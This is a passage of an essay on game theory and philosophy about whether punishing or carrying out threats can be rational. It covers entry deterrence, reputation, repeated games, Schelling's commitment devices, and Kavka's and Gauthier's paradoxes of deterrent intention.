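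To see why, suppose a bound incumbent planned to fight in some markets, and consider the last of them. Later entrants will come in whatever happens there, so an ordinary incumbent would give way in that market. In the earlier markets, an ordinary incumbent would have copied the bound one exactly, so the entrant has learned nothing about which type it faces. It still thinks the incumbent is probably ordinary, so it comes in. The bound incumbent then has to fight at a loss with nobody left to deter. It would have done better to leave that fight out of its plan, and the same argument applies to whichever fight is then the last.

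Binding itself to fight does not help the incumbent keep entrants away, because changing its plan does not change what they do. The entrants believe they already know which plan a rational incumbent would choose, and since they see the actual plan imperfectly, they put any surprising observation down to error.

Adolph and Wolfstetter did not allow an incumbent to bind itself to a random plan, and they acknowledge that some of the value of commitment might survive if it could. Their result also does not apply to incumbents that are tough by temperament and would fight without calculating whether it was worthwhile. But it does suggest that reputation cannot fully explain credible threats when everyone is known to calculate, and that somebody has to be suspected of fighting for its own sake or of following a rule without asking whether that is worthwhile.

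News from outside can also weaken a reputation. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025), entrants receive some evidence after every round about whether the incumbent is tough, independently of how it has behaved. An ordinary incumbent then gradually loses its reputation even if it never gives way. A small initial suspicion that the incumbent is tough can still deter early entrants if enough others will follow, but only if the cost of fighting is below a limit. That limit depends on how long a reputation can survive the news, and it is finite even for an incumbent that values the distant future as much as the present. If the news is very revealing, an ordinary incumbent ends up little better off than in a single encounter. The cost of punishing therefore matters more when people have other ways of finding out what the punisher is like.

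### The chain store in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the chain store game. One player was the monopolist for eight periods and faced a series of different entrants. Some monopolists were strong, meaning they did best by fighting, and others were weak, meaning they would do best by giving way if each period stood alone.

Weak monopolists fought often in the early periods, both when the experimenters had included some strong monopolists and when they had included none. The first result is what one would expect from Kreps and Wilson's model. The second looks more like what Selten expected of real people, though the players may have suspected that some monopolists were strong even when none were.

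*On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* reports that the data contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions and differed in important ways from what more general models of the same kind predict. The experiment therefore supports the broad claim that people will pay to fight early when more entrants are still to come, but gives much less support to the idea that they decide to do so by working back from the last entrant.

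Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) add that the players had so few options that it is hard to draw conclusions about real markets, where a firm can choose among many prices. They also describe a classroom experiment by Capra and others that simplified a design with several markets. Incumbents in that experiment only sometimes ended up with a monopoly.

### Dealings with no known end

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. If the incumbent expects entrants to keep coming indefinitely, or if there is always some chance of another, deterrence can work even when entrants know exactly what the incumbent wants.

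How much the future counts depends on the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of receiving 1 in the next round. It may be less than 1 because the agent is impatient, or because the next round may never come. Suppose that punishing costs *c* now, and that it secures a benefit of *v* in every later round that relenting would lose. The later benefits are worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). Punishing is worthwhile if this is at least *c*, and rearranging gives

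*d* ≥ *c*/(*c* + *v*).

In the entry game *c* is 1 and *v* is 2, so *d* must be at least 1/3. This is not very demanding. If the only reason to discount the future is that the game may end, a *d* of 1/3 means there is a two in three chance that no round follows the current one. On average half a round will follow, worth 1, which equals the loss from fighting.

The punisher must be more patient when punishing costs more. *d* would have to be at least 0.83 if fighting cost 10, but only about 0.05 if it cost 0.1. The punisher must also be more patient when the punishment takes longer to work. If the incumbent has to fight three entrants in a row before the rest stay away, it needs a *d* of about 0.69, the cube root of 1/3.

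The same figure appears in Kreps and Wilson's model with a fixed number of entrants. They found that if *d* is less than 1/(*a* + 1), which is 1/3 when *a* is 2, an ordinary incumbent gives way to the first entrant and reputation has no effect.

The argument so far assumes that relenting would lose the later benefit. It would if entrants planned to stay out as long as the incumbent had fought everyone who came in, and to come in for ever after it first gave way. Given this plan, an incumbent that has never given way should fight if *d* is at least 1/3. Entrants should stay out while they expect a fight and come in once they don't. After the incumbent has given way, it has no reason to fight, because fighting would not keep later entrants out. No one can do better by changing their strategy at any point, so this is a subgame perfect equilibrium and the threat is credible.

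In another equilibrium, every entrant comes in and the incumbent always gives way. Milgrom and Roberts note that an endless line of entrants produces many equilibria. The incumbent's payoffs don't determine which one occurs, and fighting is worth the cost only if it will in fact persuade others to stay away.

Few firms expect to last for ever. Rosenthal remarked, though, that a firm at the start of a very long but finite series of rounds would probably behave much like a firm facing an endless one. Deterrence is possible in the endless game because the players never know in advance that a round will be the last.

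### Punishing those who fail to punish

In the chain store game, later entrants punish a lenient incumbent by entering the market, which benefits them. But when the same two parties keep meeting and punishing also hurts the punisher, the victim of an offence may be tempted to let it pass. A group can remove that temptation by treating failure to punish as an offence too.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin used this idea in 1986 to prove a version of the folk theorem. They showed that if players are patient enough, a pattern of behaviour can be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever it gives each player more than the lowest payoff to which the others could hold that player. In the two-player case, after an offence both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds, then go back to the original pattern. If either stops punishing early, the punishment restarts from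 the first round. For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin needed a way to reward those who had done their share of the punishing, which is possible in most games but not all.

In 1988 Dilip Abreu showed that the rules can be very simple. His "penal code" specifies one punishment for each player. Anyone who departs from the current plan faces their own punishment from the beginning, whether they cheated originally, resisted being punished or failed to punish someone else. Under his assumptions, such a code can sustain any behaviour that a subgame perfect equilibrium can sustain.

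For example, suppose two firms meet every round and each can charge a high, low or ruinous price.

| What the firms do | Payoffs for the round |
|---|---|
| Both charge the high price | 2 each |
| One charges the low price and the other the high one | 3 for the low price, 0 for the high |
| Both charge the low price | 1 each |
| Both charge the ruinous price | −1 each |
| One charges the ruinous price and the other closes | −1 for the ruinous price, 0 for the firm that closes |

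A firm whose rival charges the ruinous price can do no better than close for the round.

The firms would like to keep prices high. If either cheats by charging the low price, both could charge the low price from then on. This punishment requires no resolve, since each firm's best reply to a low price is a low price, but it deters cheating only if *d* is at least 1/2.

A price war can be more effective. Suppose that after any cheating both firms charge the ruinous price for one round and then return to the high price, but if either firm fails to take part, they have to try again in the next round. At a *d* of 0.4, keeping to the high price is worth 3.33 in total. Cheating brings 3 at once but only 3.13 in total, including the price war and the return to high prices, so neither firm cheats.

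The firm that was cheated does better to join the price war than to close. Joining loses it 1, while closing would get it 0, but if it joins, high prices return in the next round, and its total is −1 + 1.33, or 0.33. If it closes, it only delays the war by a round, and its total is 0.4 × 0.33, or 0.13. Joining does at least as well as closing for any *d* of at least 1/3, the same condition as before with *c* = 1 and *v* = 2.

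This gives a rational agent one reason to bear the cost of punishing. If it doesn't, it will have to bear the cost later and wait longer for things to return to normal. The arrangement is peculiar in that the firm that cheated helps to punish its victim for not punishing it, but neither firm ever has to act against its own interests.

### Why not agree to forget it?

After one firm has cheated, both face a price war that neither wants. At a *d* of 0.4, fighting and then returning to high prices is worth 0.33 to each firm, while returning to high prices at once is worth 3.33. If the firms can talk to each other, both have a good reason to call off the war. A firm that expects this will cheat, collect 3, apologise and return to the high price, for a total of 4.33.

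Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin developed this objection in a 1989 paper on renegotiation. It is a new form of the pure-loss argument, which holds that the punisher would rather not punish. The reply to that argument is that others will make the punisher regret relenting. The new objection is that everyone who could do so would also rather let the matter drop.

Farrell and Maskin asked which agreements could survive renegotiation. They proposed ruling out any equilibrium that can lead to two situations, one of which both parties prefer to the other. The price war fails this test because both firms would rather go straight to the high price. A punishment can pass if the victim does at least as well during it as before the offence, because the victim then has no reason to let the offender off.

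The two firms can manage this if the offender accepts a punishment that benefits its victim. For one round, the offender charges the high price and gets 0, while the victim charges the low price and gets 3. If the offender refuses, it faces the same punishment in the next round. At a *d* of 0.6, the offender gets 3 in total by accepting and 2.8 by resisting for a round, so it accepts. The victim gets 6 by insisting on the punishment and 5 by forgiving, so it insists. A firm that cheats therefore ends up with 4.8 instead of 5, so neither firm cheats.

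This works only if *d* is at least 1/2, so the firms have to be more patient than they did for the price war. It also turns the victim's threat into a warning, as a fine does if the victim receives the money. Farrell and Maskin's solution shows that repeated dealings can support punishment after renegotiation, but the punishments it uses are no longer costly to the punisher.

That way out isn't open to the incumbent in the entry game, where both firms would gain by not fighting once the entrant is in. But the incumbent fights to influence later entrants, who are not party to any deal between the two. They don't want to help it protect its reputation, because they gain by entering if it gives way. If the incumbent calls off the fight with this entrant, it can't get the others to agree to forget that it did so. Renegotiation is therefore a much greater threat to punishment between two partners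 than to punishment meant to influence others who observe it.

Even between partners, forgiving can cost more than it seems to. The firms assume that high prices will return after the apology, but if cheats can always apologise, neither firm has much reason to expect the high price to last. A firm may prefer a price war to an agreement that its partner can break again next week.

### When nobody will learn from it

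A reputation has no value after the last round. Kreps and Wilson's ordinary incumbent gives way to the last entrant, entrant 1, even if it has fought every earlier one. An owner who is about to retire and has nobody to leave the business to is in the same position. In the formula, *d* is zero, so no punishment with a positive cost is worthwhile. An entrant that knows it is the last can therefore expect to enter safely unless it thinks the incumbent may be tough.

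Secret punishments do no better, since a reputation consists of what other people believe. A punishment cannot influence anyone's later behaviour if only the target knows about it and the target will never have another chance to offend. An agent that cares only about its reputation would do best to relent in private while everyone else believed that it had punished. Bentham similarly hoped that a punishment could look worse than it was, and Kreps and Wilson observe that appearance may be what counts for deterrence.

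Punishment may also leave many onlookers' behaviour unchanged. Some would offend whatever happened, like Milgrom and Roberts's keenest entrants. Others may already be certain that the punisher is ordinary, or think their own case is too different for them to learn anything from the punisher's conduct.

An agent can rarely be sure that it is in one of these situations. At a *d* of 0.9, a stream of 2 per round is worth 18, so giving up 1 to fight is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 18 chance that later entrants will hear of it and stay away. This reasoning applies to many punishments that look pointless at first, but not to all of them. For example, people in laboratory games pay to punish strangers whom they will not meet again.

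If punishing will not affect anyone's later behaviour, someone who defends it as an investment has to agree with the pure-loss argument that a rational agent should relent. To deter the last entrant, an ordinary incumbent would have to act before the entrant decided.

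## The view that a threat is rational if it is made binding beforehand

Suppose the incumbent faces a single entrant and no others will follow. Before the entrant decides, the incumbent signs a contract to pay 1.5 to a charity if it ever shares the market. If the entrant comes in, sharing the market leaves the incumbent with −1.5 and fighting leaves it with −1, so it fights. The entrant can work this out by backward induction, so it stays out. The incumbent gets 2 and never has to pay the charity.

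The penalty has to be larger than the cost of punishing. If the penalty were only 0.5, the incumbent would still give way and would also lose the 0.5. Schelling pointed out that a penalty too small to change what someone does is only a loss to them.

Schelling introduced the idea with the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, as the seller knows. The man makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so the seller must take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains by making some of his own options worse. An extra option can't hurt someone who decides alone and chooses well, because he can ignore it. But the option of giving way hurts the incumbent, because the entrant comes in expecting the incumbent to take it.

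Myerson (2009) writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Selten and his co-author John Harsanyi credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether players can commit themselves. The incumbent's contract makes fighting its best choice once the entrant is in, so its threat passes Selten's test for credibility and becomes what Schelling calls a warning.

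### Ways of binding oneself

The most direct way to make a threat binding is to remove the option of relenting. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the other driver as the only person who can prevent a crash. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which is based on the fact that one party to an accident may lose the power to prevent it before the other does. Automatic retaliation works in the same way. The incumbent might sign supply contracts that require it to cut its prices to a ruinous level on the day a second firm opens, even if its managers no longer want to.

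A mechanism that nobody can stop may also punish the wrong people. Schelling's example is a watchdog that bites some passers-by as well as trespassers. The owner is responsible for those bites, and they also weaken the deterrent, because someone the dog may bite either way gains less by keeping out.

The threatener can instead hand the decision to someone who will not relent. Schelling mentioned giving the power to punish to sadists, or to an agent who is paid for carrying out the threat and bears none of its other costs. A motorist who threatens to sue over an accident may not mean it, but his insurer will have many more accidents to settle, so it needs people to believe its threats. Union officials can get a similar result by stirring up their own members. If the members would throw out any official who accepted a wage below $2, the officials can't settle for $1.60, even to avoid a strike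 they would rather not have.

Delegation fails if the threatener can take the decision back. If the incumbent's owners hire an aggressive manager but can dismiss him when the entrant arrives, the entrant has little to fear.

Staking money has a similar weakness. Once the entrant has come in, the incumbent can offer the charity 0.5 to waive the penalty. Both would gain, since the incumbent would lose 0.5 instead of 1, and the charity would get nothing without the deal because the incumbent would fight. An entrant that foresees this will come in. Schelling saw the same problem in the house sale, where the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. He suggested betting with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagined firms that specialised in such contracts and whose business depended on never renegotiating them.

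A threatener can also stake its reputation by announcing the threat so publicly that backing down would disgrace it. This works only if the relevant people learn both what it threatened and what it did. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century history of India on bards who carried treasure through dangerous country and guaranteed agreements between chiefs. If a robber approached or a chief broke his word, the bard would gash his own limbs and, if that failed, stab himself in the heart. Few people wanted to be responsible for a bard's death, and the bards carried out their threats because their caste's importance depended on doing so.

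### How much the cost counts in advance

Let *g* now stand for what deterrence is worth to the threatener, *c* for the cost of punishing, and *q* for the probability that the target defies the threat anyway. Suppose that without a binding threat the target would certainly go ahead and the threatener would acquiesce, for a payoff of 0. If the threatener binds itself, its average payoff is

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qc*,

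which is more than 0 if *q* is less than *g*/(*g* + *c*). Schelling's figures give the same condition. In the entry game *g* is 2 and *c* is 1, so the threshold is 2/3, as it was for a threat that the incumbent could not back down from.

The threshold falls as fighting becomes more expensive:

| Cost of fighting | The incumbent should bind itself if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
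| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 2% |

Once a rival has entered, an incumbent should never pay 3 for a fight that could at best keep one later entrant out of a market worth 2. But it may well be right to bind itself to that fight in advance, because it will probably never have to fight. If the threat fails one time in twenty, the fight costs 0.15 on average and deterrence brings in an average of 1.9.

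The argument that punishing is pure loss counts the full cost, *c*, because it starts after the threat has failed. Someone deciding whether to make the threat binding should count only the expected cost, *qc*. Schelling pointed out that a threat, unlike a promise, is costly when it fails rather than when it succeeds. If a threat were certain to work, the cost of carrying it out would not matter. But certainty is rare, and when the punishment is very expensive, even a small chance of failure matters a great deal. The target may not hear of the threat, may already have bound itself to go ahead, or may want the market much more than the incumbent supposes.

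The formula also gives too large a benefit if the target might have held back without a threat. If the entrant would stay out half the time anyway, an incumbent that does nothing averages 1, and binding itself helps only if *q* is below 1/3.

### Leaving something to chance

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats manipulating risk as a separate way to make a threat credible, alongside reducing one's freedom of action and changing one's later payoffs. Manipulating risk is useful when the only punishment available is too terrible for anyone to choose deliberately. In Schelling's example, a man in a rowing boat tells his companion to row or he will tip the boat and drown them both. The companion doesn't believe him. If the man starts rocking the boat, his companion has more reason to worry, because it may tip over without anyone deciding to tip it.

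The threatener also loses less on average from a failed threat if punishment is only a risk, not a certainty. In the entry game, a chance of a fight just above one half is enough to keep the entrant out. If the incumbent can bind itself to toss a coin weighted very slightly towards fighting, it loses only about 0.5 on average when the threat fails. It should then make the threat if the chance of failure is below 4/5, instead of 2/3. With a 70 per cent chance of failure, the incumbent would lose 0.1 on average by binding itself to fight for certain, but gain 0.25 by binding itself to the coin. This assumes, as in Schelling's simplest model, that the entrants who defy the coin would also have defied a certain fight. If the milder threat fails more often, its advantage shrinks.

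A threat that leaves war to chance works only if the threatener does not control the outcome. If it says only that it may or may not fight, the target can guess that it will prefer not to when the time comes. Schelling thought that in a nuclear crisis the risk comes from governments' imperfect control over events, since false alarms, misread intentions and hasty decisions by subordinates could start a war that neither side wanted. He described the brink of war as a curved slope on which a person may slip, rather than a cliff edge from which the person would have to jump. On this account, sending a small force that would surely lose can still deter, because it makes a larger war slightly more likely.

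### Irreversible, visible and early

A commitment has to come before the target's choice. If the entrant has already built its factory and can't get its money back, the incumbent's contract only guarantees a fight. Schelling thought the target's best defence was to act before being threatened, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

The target also has to know about the commitment. Schelling imagined people who bargain by letter and whose offers become final when they sign them. One may sign without knowing that the other has just signed an incompatible offer, and then both are bound to offers that can't be reconciled. A secret commitment is worse than none, because it can't deter anyone but still obliges the person who made it to punish.

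The hardest condition to satisfy is irreversibility. Once the target has defied the threat, both sides would be better off if the threatener could get out of its commitment, and they may look for a way out together. If the incumbent has sworn to fight "unfair competition", for example, both firms have an interest in deciding that the entrant's competition is fair. Schelling therefore advised tying threats to acts that everyone can see, such as carrying a weapon rather than intending to use it, and leaving as little as possible to judgement. A threat this precise also commits the threatener to punishing in cases where it would have liked to make an exception.

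### Commitments that the target sees imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in what the second player observes can eliminate the advantage of moving first. A commitment that the target sees almost perfectly can therefore be worth much less than one it sees perfectly.

The same thing happens in the entry game if binding costs the incumbent something, say 0.1 in legal fees. Suppose the entrant gets a report on whether the incumbent is bound, and one report in a hundred is wrong. If the entrant is certain that the incumbent will bind itself, it will treat any report to the contrary as an error and stay out. But then the incumbent could skip the contract and save the 0.1 without changing what the entrant does, so the entrant's expectation would be mistaken. If neither firm randomises, then in the only equilibrium the incumbent doesn't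 bind itself and the entrant comes in whatever the report says. Adolph and Wolfstetter's result about reputation rests on similar reasoning.

If binding cost nothing and the threat never failed, the incumbent would save nothing by skipping the contract, and the argument would not apply. But if some entrants will come in regardless, binding has a cost even when the contract itself is free, because the incumbent has to fight entrants it could otherwise have left alone.

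Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that his game always has such an equilibrium with an outcome close to that of perfect observation when errors are rare. In the entry game with the 0.1 fee, the incumbent binds itself 99 times in 100. A report that it is unbound is then as likely to be false as true. After such a report, the entrant does equally well by entering or staying out, and it stays out about 95 per cent of the time. The incumbent averages about 1.898, compared with 1.9 under perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, except in games with exceptional payoffs, small errors leave at least one subgame perfect outcome nearly unchanged for any number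 of players.

Theory doesn't settle which equilibrium people would reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports a test with students who played five rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. The first player chose between two options modelled on a large and a small output, and earned 4.80 by successfully committing to the large one but only 3.20 in Bagwell's equilibrium, in which no first player chooses the large output. The second player saw a signal of that choice. When 1 per cent of signals were wrong, 19 of the 20 first players chose the large output in the last round. When 10 per cent were wrong, 14 did, the same number as when all the signals were right. The experiment is good evidence that people can profit from commitments that others see imperfectly, though nobody in it had to bind themselves to a punishment.

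Commitment can also lose its value if the target has to pay to observe it. An entrant that is sure what the contract says won't pay a lawyer to read it, and if nobody will read the contract, the incumbent has no reason to sign it. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) found that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first player's move leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. Here too, randomising can restore the advantage. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) describes contests in which the second player chooses how precise the information it buys will be, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. A threatener would still be wise to make its commitment easy to notice and check.

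### Policies that governments would not keep to

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a similar problem in public policy. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they argued that the policy a government should adopt in advance is often one it would do better to abandon later, and that people who foresee this will act on that expectation.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose 100 families would each gain 1 by building a house there. Without a dam, floods would cost them 200 in total, and a dam would cost taxpayers 150. The government announces that it will not build one. If the families believed this, they would stay away, since each would lose 2 to floods for a gain of 1. But once the houses are there, the dam saves more than it costs, so the government builds it. The families can foresee this and move in, and society ends up 50 worse off than if they had stayed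 away.

Refusing to build the dam corresponds to fighting in the entry game, and the government relents for the same reason as the incumbent. The government's threat is hard to believe because it cares about the families' welfare, so the difficulty does not depend on hostility or selfishness. Kydland and Prescott's remedy, which resembles Schelling's, was to adopt simple rules that are hard to change. They suggested that Congress might legislate rules for economic policy that would take effect only after a two-year delay.

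### Threateners who differ in resolve

In the cases discussed so far, everyone knows that the threatener would relent unless it bound itself. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) consider a state defending a territory against a challenger that doesn't know whether the state is resolute enough to fight. The state can stake its reputation, so that it suffers a loss (an "audience cost") if it backs down when challenged.

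If the loss is large enough, even a weak defender will fight. In their example, a weak defender values the territory at 0.8 and would lose 1.02 on average by going to war instead of conceding. By the formula above, it should bind itself only if fewer than 44 per cent of challengers would attack a defender that was sure to fight. Otherwise it does better to remain free to concede. Binding also causes wars that would not otherwise happen, because weak defenders then fight the challengers that nothing deters.

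A small audience cost can also lead to more wars. Weak defenders can then risk bluffing, so challengers sometimes test a defender that turns out to be resolute. Sawada and colleagues report some evidence that audience costs exist, but less evidence that they are usually large enough to bind anyone.

They propose a different commitment for states that can't stake enough. Before it knows how resolute it will be, the state adopts a law or an automated system that fixes which visible and costly step it will take at each level of resolve, such as a mobilisation. It stays free to fight or back down. Because the state can't send a false signal, even an inexpensive step is informative, and the state does better on average than with a small audience cost. But this commitment makes a weak state reveal its weakness, so only states that would fight anyway can deter with it.

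Other people may also be unable to tell how firmly someone is bound. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies this for promises. In his example, a borrower who defaults loses her assets to the lender, so owning more assets makes her promise to repay more credible. If the lender can see her assets, she can borrow on terms that earn her 0.25 when they are worth 0.75, and 0.16 when they are worth 0.24. If only she knows what she owns, and 0.24 is the lowest value the lender thinks possible, she earns 0.16 in both cases. This result relies on an assumption about how lenders interpret unexpected offers, and Li does not prove the same for threats. But it suggests that a threatener should not count on benefiting from a commitment whose strength the target can't verify.

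### What the bound agent no longer decides

Someone who thinks that punishing after the fact is pure loss can accept nearly all of this, because neither example involves a free agent knowingly giving something up for nothing. The driver who can't stop doesn't decide whether to crash, so crashing is neither a rational nor an irrational choice. The incumbent that has signed the contract does decide whether to fight, but the contract has cut its cost of punishing from 1 to −0.5, so fighting is now the cheaper option.

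Binding oneself beforehand is also an ordinary rational choice, even under causal decision theory. The need for a contract supports the pure-loss argument, since an incumbent would not need one if everyone expected it to fight without being bound.

Most of the devices also depend on someone else's willingness to act. A contract binds the incumbent only if a court will enforce it, and a delegate must want to punish or have his own reason to do so. Staking one's reputation works only if other people will treat the threatener differently if he backs down.

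If the incumbent's lawyers find a way out of the contract after the entrant has come in, the incumbent again faces a choice between 0 and −1, and the commitment view does not explain why it should choose −1. An incumbent that has only decided to fight, with nothing binding it to that decision, faces the same choice.

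## Whether an agent who was right to threaten should carry the threat out

Suppose the incumbent has no contract, no delegate and only one entrant to deal with. All it can do in advance is decide to fight. The entrant would see through a bluff, but a sincere intention to fight would keep it out nine times in ten. Forming that intention is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1, or 1.7 on average, while bluffing and saying nothing are both worth 0. If the entrant comes in anyway, the incumbent gets −1 if it fights as it intended and 0 if it changes its mind.

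On these figures, the incumbent apparently ought to form the intention to fight and ought not to act on it. But if it knows that it ought not to fight, and expects to do what it ought, it can hardly intend to fight. Philosophers discussed this problem in the later years of the Cold War, usually using the example of nuclear retaliation, and gave several incompatible answers.

### Kavka's paradoxes

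In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. If it bluffed, its enemy would probably find out through leaks or spies. Yet if the enemy did attack, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people. Kavka called this a special deterrent situation, and he thought such situations were rare because bluffing is usually a promising option.

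He drew three conclusions, which he admitted sound absurd:

- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- An agent that is both rational and morally good cannot form this intention, although a vengeful agent could.
- It can therefore be right for a good agent to corrupt itself, by setting out to acquire worse values.

Moral philosophers have generally assumed that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. A man who plans a murder, and fails only because his victim has a heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. But an intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention also influences other people. If it influences them as the agent hopes, the act never takes place. An agent can therefore badly want to have the intention without any desire to carry it out.

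Wanting to have an intention is not enough to produce it. Someone who swears to retaliate is only trying to form the intention, and he will fail if he still believes he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Kavka thought he would need something like a programme of re-education to change his values. He compared this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Someone who changes his values this way delegates the decision to his future self, much as Schelling's threatener might hand it to a sadist.

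An incumbent deciding whether to start a price war doesn't face these moral questions, but Kavka found the same conflict in rationality. An intention ends the act of forming it and begins the act of carrying it out, and we can judge it as part of either. The two judgements usually agree, but they conflict for a small country that can deter invasion only by being disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. David Lewis pointed out in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that the moral and rational problems coincide when the agent's aims are good and urgent enough, because it would then be wrong to pursue them irrationally.

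### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, described a case that involves neither threats nor morality. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account hours before it is time to drink, and you can keep it whether or not you drink.

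Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You can foresee tonight that you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind tomorrow, you don't intend to drink. The billionaire's contract rules out the obvious ways around this, such as hiring a hypnotist, or hiring a killer to shoot you if you don't drink.

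Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. A reward for intending to do something doesn't produce the intention, just as a reward for believing that it is raining doesn't produce that belief on a dry day.

The incumbent has the same difficulty. Each of these four claims about it is plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. Forming the intention to fight is the rational thing for the incumbent to do.
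2. Fighting would be irrational once the entrant had come in.
3. A fully rational agent cannot sincerely intend to do what it knows would be irrational when the time came.
4. A fully rational agent can do whatever it is rational for it to do.

If forming the intention to fight is rational but fighting would be irrational, two principles conflict. The principle that rational agents can do what is rational implies that a fully rational incumbent can form the intention, while the principle that rational agents can't intend what they know to be irrational implies that it can't.

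Kavka would give up the claim that a fully rational agent can always do what is rational. He thinks an agent has to be defective in some way to have a deterrent intention, and that it should sometimes make itself defective. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, instead argues that a fully rational agent can form and keep a deterrent intention while knowing that it would be irrational to act on it.

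### Gauthier's first answer

In a 1984 paper on deterrence and rationality, David Gauthier denied that retaliating would be irrational. He argued "from the rationality of intention to the rationality of action" (quoted by Lewis). Duncan MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) sets out the argument as follows. A rational agent does what it expects to serve its aims best, and forming the intention to retaliate does that, so forming it is rational. But nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too, even though it will not serve the agent's aims when the time comes.

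As it stands, this looks like wishful thinking. It would certainly be convenient for the incumbent if fighting were rational, but that doesn't make it so. Gauthier's defence was that what counts as a rational way of choosing depends on how well it serves the chooser's aims. An incumbent that judges each act separately by its results gets 0, because it can't sincerely intend to fight. If it first adopts the most useful disposition and then acts on it, it averages 1.7. Gauthier concluded that the second way of choosing is the rational one, and it involves fighting when deterrence fails. (His view is a forerunner of what the updateless theories call policy choice.)

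He thought an agent could drop an intention if its circumstances turned out to be quite different from those it had envisaged, or if it came to think that it had lacked good reason to form the intention. But the failure of a threat was not enough reason to drop the intention to carry it out, because the agent had allowed for that possibility when it decided to make the threat.

MacIntosh reports an objection by Mark Vorobej. The most useful disposition for the incumbent is to fight before the entrant has decided, but to give way once the entrant is in. If acts are rational when they express the most useful disposition, the incumbent should then change its disposition and give way, and it can foresee this when it tries to form the intention to fight.

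Gauthier could reply that the most useful kind of agent to be is one that doesn't reconsider. MacIntosh answers that this, too, is true only until the entrant comes in, after which it is more useful to be an agent that reconsiders. Under Gauthier's principle, then, the incumbent should fight if it applies the principle before entry, but give way if it applies the principle afterward. To conclude that the incumbent should fight, Gauthier needed a reason to prefer the earlier moment, which is the point in dispute. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought his calculation made sense only if some prior commitment ensured that the agent would carry out the threat. But with such a commitment in place, the incumbent would no longer have to decide whether to carry it out.

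### Two acts, two judgements

Lewis sided with Kavka. He agreed with Gauthier that the agent should form the intention to retaliate, but denied that this settled whether it should retaliate. Gauthier had said that nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and the first can be right while the second is wrong.

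On this view, the incumbent was right to decide to fight, but it should change its mind if the entrant comes in. It may well fail to do so, because it sincerely intended to fight, and Lewis regretted that doing the right thing can lead someone to do the wrong thing later. The incumbent then loses 1, which was a risk it took for a good chance of gaining 2, but that doesn't make the fight itself rational.

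Lewis took the same approach to people. He imagined military officers who sincerely intend to retaliate to protect their country, and are therefore ready to massacre people for no purpose once there is no country left to protect. He held that such a person is a mixture of good and evil, and that nobody needs an overall verdict.

It is less clear whether Lewis thought an agent who forms the intention is fully rational. Kroon reads him as holding that such an agent must be partly irrational. But Kroon adds that Lewis told him in conversation that this follows only if the standard for full rationality is very high, perhaps inappropriately high. By a lower standard, an agent could count as rational overall while intending something that it would be irrational to do.

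Lewis thought the paradox didn't apply to the nuclear deterrence the United States actually practised, and called that case "completely bogus". Kroon disagreed, and thought some real governments had held the kind of intention in question, though perhaps not consistently. The entry game avoids this dispute because it specifies what the incumbent intends and would gain.

### Making oneself irrational

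Derek Parfit gave a related argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and the man fears that the robber will kill them all whether or not he opens it. He takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time. He begs the robber to go on hurting him, and since threats no longer affect him, the robber can gain nothing by making them. The man acts irrationally under the drug, but it was rational for him to take it.

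The drug protects the man from someone else's threat, but a similar drug could make the incumbent's own threat credible by convincing it that fighting an entrant is always sensible. The belief would be false, and acting on it would be irrational, but the incumbent would be better off on average with it. An incumbent that knows what is rational may therefore have reason to lose that knowledge.

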